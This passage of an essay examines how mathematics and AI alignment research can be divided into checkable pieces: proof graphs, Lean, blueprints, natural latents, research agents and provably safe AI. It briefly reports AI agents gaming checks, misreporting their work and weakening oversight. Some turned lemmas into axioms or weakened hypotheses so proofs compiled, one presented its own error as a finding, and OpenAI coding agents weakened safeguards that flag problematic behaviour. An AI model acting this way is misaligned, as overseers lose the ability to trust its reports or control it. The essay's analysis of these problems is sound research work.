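Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in the prompt to test whether models can follow a plan rather than make one. They also counted votes only when the answers matched exactly. Puzzle moves are easy to compare this way, but two correct proofs of a lemma rarely use the same words, so someone would have to judge whether they are equivalent. Larger pieces make this harder, since two long answers can differ in more places. The experiment shows that a fallible worker can be reliable over a million steps when the steps are tiny and the plan is already known. Meyerson and colleagues leave open which important problems can be divided into steps that small.

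### Facts that Danus can take back

Danus works on problems that are much harder to divide. Several AI workers search for a proof in ordinary mathematical language. When a worker has a candidate proof, it submits the statement, the proof and a list of the earlier facts it used. A separate AI agent, the verifier, reads the proof and can look up those facts. If the verifier accepts the proof, the statement becomes a fact that every worker can use. A main agent reads the growing graph of facts every hour or two and decides what the workers should try next.

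The verifier starts afresh with each submission, so it doesn't inherit the worker's bias toward accepting the proof. But the workers and the verifier both run on GPT-5.5, so they may miss the same errors.

When someone finds that a fact is false, Danus withdraws it and everything that depends on it. This happened in one of the six problems that Liu and colleagues describe, a conjecture about singularities. Mathematicians who read the finished paper noticed that one of its references defined "nilpotent" incorrectly, and that a step in the proof relied on that definition. Danus withdrew 23 facts, kept 687, found a better reference and rebuilt the proof. The verifier had missed the mistake because it treats published references as correct. Axiom's agents found Walter's forty-year-old mistake because Lean does not.

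In the run with 3,157 facts, seven workers spent about five days on a problem in combinatorics and geometry. The longest chain had 54 facts, each depending on the one before. An earlier system with the same kind of workers and verifier, but without the graph, had failed on the problem three times. This is good evidence that the shared graph and planning helped, though it comes from one problem and Danus also had more workers.

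When mathematicians checked the resulting paper, they found one lemma that was true but lacked a valid proof. They had also noticed that Danus had solved an easier version of the problem they set, and it then solved the original. Like Lean's kernel, the verifier had no access to the mathematicians' intentions.

Liu and colleagues say that the verifier almost never accepts a flawed proof. This one success partly supports their claim. If one fact in 100 were false, all 664 supporting facts would be true in only about one run in 800, so an error rate that high is unlikely. But if one in 1,000 were false, all 664 would still be true about half the time, so the success doesn't show whether the verifier is good enough for longer proofs. The mathematicians also checked the papers, not the whole graphs, so nobody knows how many of the other 2,493 facts are false.

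Danus made further mistakes when it turned its facts into papers, sometimes compressing several correct facts into one sentence and getting the connection between them wrong. It therefore sends the whole draft back to the verifier. Experts still check the final version, and they typically took a week or two to check what Danus had produced in a day or two.

### Blueprints for scientific arguments

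Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, proposes that scientists publish a blueprint with each paper. AI has made plausible papers easy to write, but readers still have to work out from the prose which evidence supports which claim. An author could record these links once in a graph, and reviewers could divide the graph among themselves.

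The proposal is named after Lean's blueprints but needs more kinds of node, including claims, evidence, assumptions and open questions. An arrow can show that one node supports or contradicts another. A reviewer who doubts a claim can attach an objection, called a "risk", for the author to answer.

Some premises support a claim only together. Ma argues, for example, that the old filters against unreliable papers have weakened because papers used to take a lot of work to produce, now take little, and still take a lot to check. All three premises lead to a "synthesis" node, which explains in prose how they combine. An author could misuse such a node to avoid splitting an argument properly. The graph would then look tidy but have all the difficulty in one place, as in the Lean projects that stalled on one lemma.

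Software can flag a claim that an author has marked as supported without linking it to any support, but it can't judge whether the support is good enough. An AI system could produce a plausible but worthless blueprint, just as it can produce a worthless paper. Ma does expect a graph to make some inconsistencies easier to find.

There is little evidence yet that such blueprints help readers find errors. Ma has built a prototype, calls the benefit a hypothesis, and suggests testing it by comparing how many errors reviewers find in papers and in the corresponding blueprints. Of the studies described here, the film-review experiment comes closest to such a test. It shows that people can reject some false claims by looking at single steps, but Ought didn't compare these judges with others who had read the whole review. Under one rule for combining the judgments, the method wrongly accepted nine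 claims, and in eight of those cases the judges didn't notice that important evidence was missing. A blueprint could have the same weakness, because it shows readers only the evidence its author included.

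## Which parts of AI alignment research can be checked in pieces

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, even when the systems' work becomes too hard for people to check directly. Some of their research is mathematics, which Lean can check like any other mathematics. But they also write code, run experiments and argue about concepts, and the checkers for that work are weaker.

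### Theorems, code, measurements and concepts

Researchers who study the inner workings of language models often use TransformerLens, a software library that Neel Nanda created. It rebuilds published models so that people can read and change the numbers passing between their layers. This is useful only if the rebuilt model behaves like the original, so the library's tests run models on sample text and compare the results with expected values. These tests would not catch a mistake that affects only other kinds of text.

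In some experiments, researchers fix a measure in advance. Burns, Izmailov, Kirchner and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a strong model can learn from a weaker model's answers without copying its mistakes. This stands in for a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Their measure is the share of the gap between the two models that training closes:

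share recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

The student is the strong model trained on the weak supervisor's answers, and the ceiling is the same strong model trained on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 81% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered 70% of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. Many workers could each try a different training method and compare how much of the gap they recover. But this measure doesn't show whether a method would work with human supervisors. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may imitate human errors more easily than today's models imitate a weaker model's errors.

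Conceptual claims have no such score. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that different minds observing the same world tend to form many of the same concepts, such as "tree". If so, people have a better chance of finding their own concepts inside an AI system. Other researchers can look for counterexamples, but they may disagree about what counts as a mind or as the same concept. Wentworth and David Lorell have turned part of the idea into definitions and theorems about "natural latents".

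| Work | Statement | Proof | Checker | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem about natural latents | A formal statement in Lean | A Lean proof | The kernel | A statement that means something else |
| Code in TransformerLens | The rebuilt model behaves like the original | The program | Tests on sample text | Errors on other text |
| Weak-to-strong experiment | A method recovers a given share of the gap | The student's answers | A scoring program | A score that doesn't predict the case people care about |
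| Claim about shared concepts | Different minds form the same concepts | Arguments and examples | Other researchers | Anything they all overlook |

A single research project usually needs several of these. Even a perfect proof about natural latents applies to AI systems only if their concepts resemble natural latents, and Lean can't check whether they do.

### The natural latents theorem

Suppose two people photograph the same coin on a table, each in their own lighting. Once we know which side of the coin faces up, we can learn nothing more about one photograph from the other. We can also learn as much about which side faces up from either photograph alone as from both together. A variable with both properties is a natural latent.

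Real variables usually have these properties only approximately. The conditional mutual information I(X;Y|V) measures how much X and Y still reveal about each other when we know V, and it is zero when they reveal nothing. The total error of V is

I(X;Y|V) + I(V;X|Y) + I(V;Y|X).

V may include randomness of its own, as when someone flips a second coin to decide whether to report the side. A deterministic latent Γ (the Greek letter gamma) is a fixed function of the observations, which makes it easier to work with. Its error is

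I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y),

where H(Γ|X) is the uncertainty about Γ that remains after we see X. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to prove that there is one constant C for which, whatever the finite observables X and Y are, some Γ has an error at most C times that of any V. Then a good latent with randomness would guarantee a fairly good one without it.

In 2025 they thought they had a proof with C = 9, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that an important intermediate step was invalid, so the proof failed. In 2026 Lorell spent about a month trying different ways of using language models to formalize and prove the result in Lean, which produced a proof with C = 1771. Lorell had not read that proof carefully and declined to write it out in prose because it was too ugly to show anyone.

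Other people soon improved it, mostly with AI help, bringing the constant down to 698, then 517, then 96. Alexis Olson combined several people's work into a single Lean proof, with a blueprint, that C can be below 7. As with the exponent in the PFR project, people could build on each other's results without first deciding whom to trust. The early guesses about the best possible constant were too low. Lorell's numerical tests suggested about 1.838, roughly the value Gillen and Harwood had found. Participants then raised the lower bound, first to about 1.94 with what one of them believed was a Lean proof, and later above 2 with an explicit example and exact computer arithmetic outside Lean.

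Another researcher had already spent about two weeks prompting Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's models, for a proof in the background. This produced a claimed proof of a similar result with a large constant. The researcher didn't trust the argument and pushed the model to formalize it, but gave up after a week of repeated estimates that only a couple more sessions remained. By then the model had found and fixed flaws dozens of times, and the researcher couldn't tell how much of the proof was valid.

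This shows that someone who knew the problem well could not judge an AI proof from its text or from how confidently the model described its progress, though the written proof may still have been repairable. Gillen and Harwood found the flaw in the 2025 proof by reading it, but few arguments get such careful readers. A flaw can also spread to other work before anyone finds it. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three of its AI-generated mathematics manuscripts the day after releasing them because a sign error had undermined one argument and work that depended on it.

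### What readers of the proof still had to check

Lean accepted the proof, but this did not show that the formal theorem was the one Wentworth and Lorell wanted. One reader could check because they had formalized the same conjecture by hand before Lorell announced the proof. The reader wrote a little code to connect the two versions and ran comparator, a tool that tests a proof against a trusted statement. After that, the reader did not need to trust any AI output. But few theorems have an independent human formalization.

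An extension to more than two observations shows how easily someone can miss a mistake when checking definitions. Its author had read the formal statements, which GPT-5.6 had helped produce, and was happy with them, but noticed only afterward that the proof covered *weak* natural latents instead of the intended *strong* ones. A strong latent can be recovered from any single observation, while a weak one only has to be recoverable when any one observation is missing. Suppose the observations are two random bits, a and b, and a third bit that is 1 exactly when a and b differ. Any two of the three reveal both a and b, but no single one does. The weak and strong conditions are the same when there are only two observations, so the original theorem did not expose the difference. The author later proved bounds for both.

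Readers also had to decide which theorem was worth proving. One wanted a stronger result, in which Γ must separate X and Y at least as well as V does, and only the remaining error may grow by a constant factor. A Claude model found a counterexample. Let X be a fair coin flip and Y a copy of it that is sometimes wrong. V reveals X one time in a hundred and is otherwise blank. V separates X and Y slightly, so Γ can't be constant, because a constant doesn't separate them at all. But any other Γ has at least 100 times V's remaining error. If V reveals X one time in a million, the factor is a million, so no constant factor works. The argument is short enough to check by hand, and the reader agreed that the stronger result was false.

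Lorell's proof gave little insight into why the theorem is true. Lorell expected a proof close to the best constant to be more informative, since a proof with C = 500 would probably rely on steps that have little to do with the structure of the problem. One contributor who had used many tokens on the theorem also doubted that it mattered much to the wider research on shared concepts.

In this case, people had at least posed the conjecture. *Causal Smith* (Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) describes a system that also invents the theorem, in causal inference, the mathematics of how interventions change outcomes. Its agents write a result in prose, store it as a dependency graph, and give each node a statement in Lean. An audit then compares each formal statement with the prose before the agents prove it. The audit is necessary because a flawed formalization can still compile, as happened in two runs.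 In one, an agent had turned the hard lemmas into axioms. In the other, a model had changed a hypothesis, so the Lean theorem was weaker than the paper's.

Such a pipeline would suit alignment theory that researchers can state as precisely as causal inference. But a model writes both the prose and the Lean, so even a perfect match between them doesn't show that the theorem answers a question anyone had. Another model may also judge that poorly. Tan and Syrgkanis cite tests in which language models acting as reviewers accepted deliberately fabricated papers up to 82% of the time.

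### AI agents as research workers

AI companies already divide a lot of their research among agents, though they publish little about how this works on alignment problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company has an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher, which could also work on alignment, by March 2028. For now, people choose the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and more than half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

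Their record has improved since. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's November estimates of how often agents succeed without help:

| Task | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | | 79% (August to mid-October) |
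| Writing code to run and serve models | | 25% (August to mid-October) |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so better delegation could explain part of the improvement.

The last two rows suggest that work can be easy to check but still hard for agents to do. Tests can usually catch serving code that doesn't run or gives wrong outputs, yet agents succeeded at this work only a quarter of the time. It is harder to tell whether someone watching a training run has missed a problem, so the 79% may be too high.

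The OpenAI figures on safety work measure effort more than results. Contributions classified as safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any area the company tracks. OpenAI links the rise to new hires, staff moving into safety work, and the aftermath of a security incident in July. In October it reported that two of its coding agents had weakened internal safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. An agent that works on alignment code may therefore be able to change the checks on its own behaviour. LeanMarathon addressed a milder version of this problem by preventing its agents from editing the statements they had to prove.

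When a task has a fixed measure, people can at least compare the results fairly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned them one of two Claude models. Participants using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The measure was the program's running time, which left little to dispute about the outcome. Most alignment questions don't have such a natural measure, and a badly chosen one can reward the wrong work.

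Agents have more trouble with open-ended research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where they work. The best models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work, and did better on clearly defined tasks than on ones that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, an error that a checker would have missed by only recalculating the 22%.

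Newer models still have this problem. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These weaknesses matter for dividing up research because other workers build on whatever the first one reports as the finding.

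The division of labour between people and AI agents may still change quickly. In interviews that The Rundown AI summarizes, OpenAI researchers criticized the agents' judgment and said that the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed came from people. But they also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

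### Proving that an AI system is safe

Some researchers want to give AI safety itself a statement, a proof and a checker. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, propose that people run powerful AI only if it comes with a proof, which a program can check, that it meets their requirements. Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues (2024) develop a broader version in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The argument needs four premises:

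1. People can write a formal specification of what the system must not do or cause.
2. They can write a mathematical model of the world that covers the system's relevant effects.
3. Somebody, possibly another AI system, can prove that within this model the system meets the specification, or breaks it only with an acceptably low probability. A trusted program can check the proof.
4. The system that runs is the one the proof describes, and it can't run without a valid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware to enforce this.

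If all four hold, nobody has to trust the AI system or understand how it works, just as nobody has to trust whoever wrote a Lean proof. A more intelligent system still can't do something that a correct proof rules out.

The premises are plausible for some narrow systems. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues proved properties of neural networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network receives five numbers, such as the distance to another aircraft and the speeds of both, and recommends whether to turn. One property, proved for 42 networks, is that the network never reports "no conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within certain ranges of distance and speed. The specification is just a few inequalities, but it covers only the numbers the network receives. If a sensor reports the wrong distance, the proof is still valid but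 the aircraft may collide. Ruling that out would also require a model of the sensors.

There is no accepted formal definition of harm for a general assistant that gives medical advice, writes code and talks to millions of people, and no accepted model of how people will react to what it writes. Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world, and that models of complex things like human bodies and societies are too rough to support strong guarantees. Even a good model would need accurate data about the world's current state. Specifying harm also raises the faithfulness problem in a harder form. Mathematicians checking a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem know what it should state, but there is no agreed statement of "causes no serious harm" to compare a specification with, and a capable system might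 find whatever the specification left out.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that their approach doesn't require a complete theory of human values or a perfect model of the world, and that developers can start with specific tasks and cautious requirements. For an AI system that helps run an electricity grid, the specification could require voltages to stay within set limits. The model could allow for a wide range of demand and equipment failures, and the proof would have to cover all of them. People could then inspect and dispute these assumptions, which ordinary testing often leaves unstated. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded a £59 million programme to develop the approach, with Dalrymple as the programme's first director.

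This is a good reply for electricity grids, but it gives up much of the original promise. People worry most about general systems, which are useful partly because nobody has to specify each task in advance. A company whose rivals sell unrestricted assistants would have a strong reason not to limit its own assistants to tasks with good formal models.

Later progress has mostly helped with the third premise. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal, Kwa and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small networks, built like language models, that were trained to pick the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 17 million possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. A model that reads 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs, which is too many to try. Gross and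 colleagues therefore used what they had learned about how the networks work to write shorter proofs. Shorter proofs often gave weaker bounds, and small errors not covered by the researchers' explanations of the networks added up, which would be a serious obstacle in a larger model.

AI provers have also made it much easier to verify ordinary programs, such as the Lean checker con-leche. But con-leche's guarantee, that it never accepts a contradiction, was already a precise mathematical statement. A better prover can't prove that an AI assistant never manipulates its users until somebody has defined manipulation, and people would still have to judge whether the definition is right.
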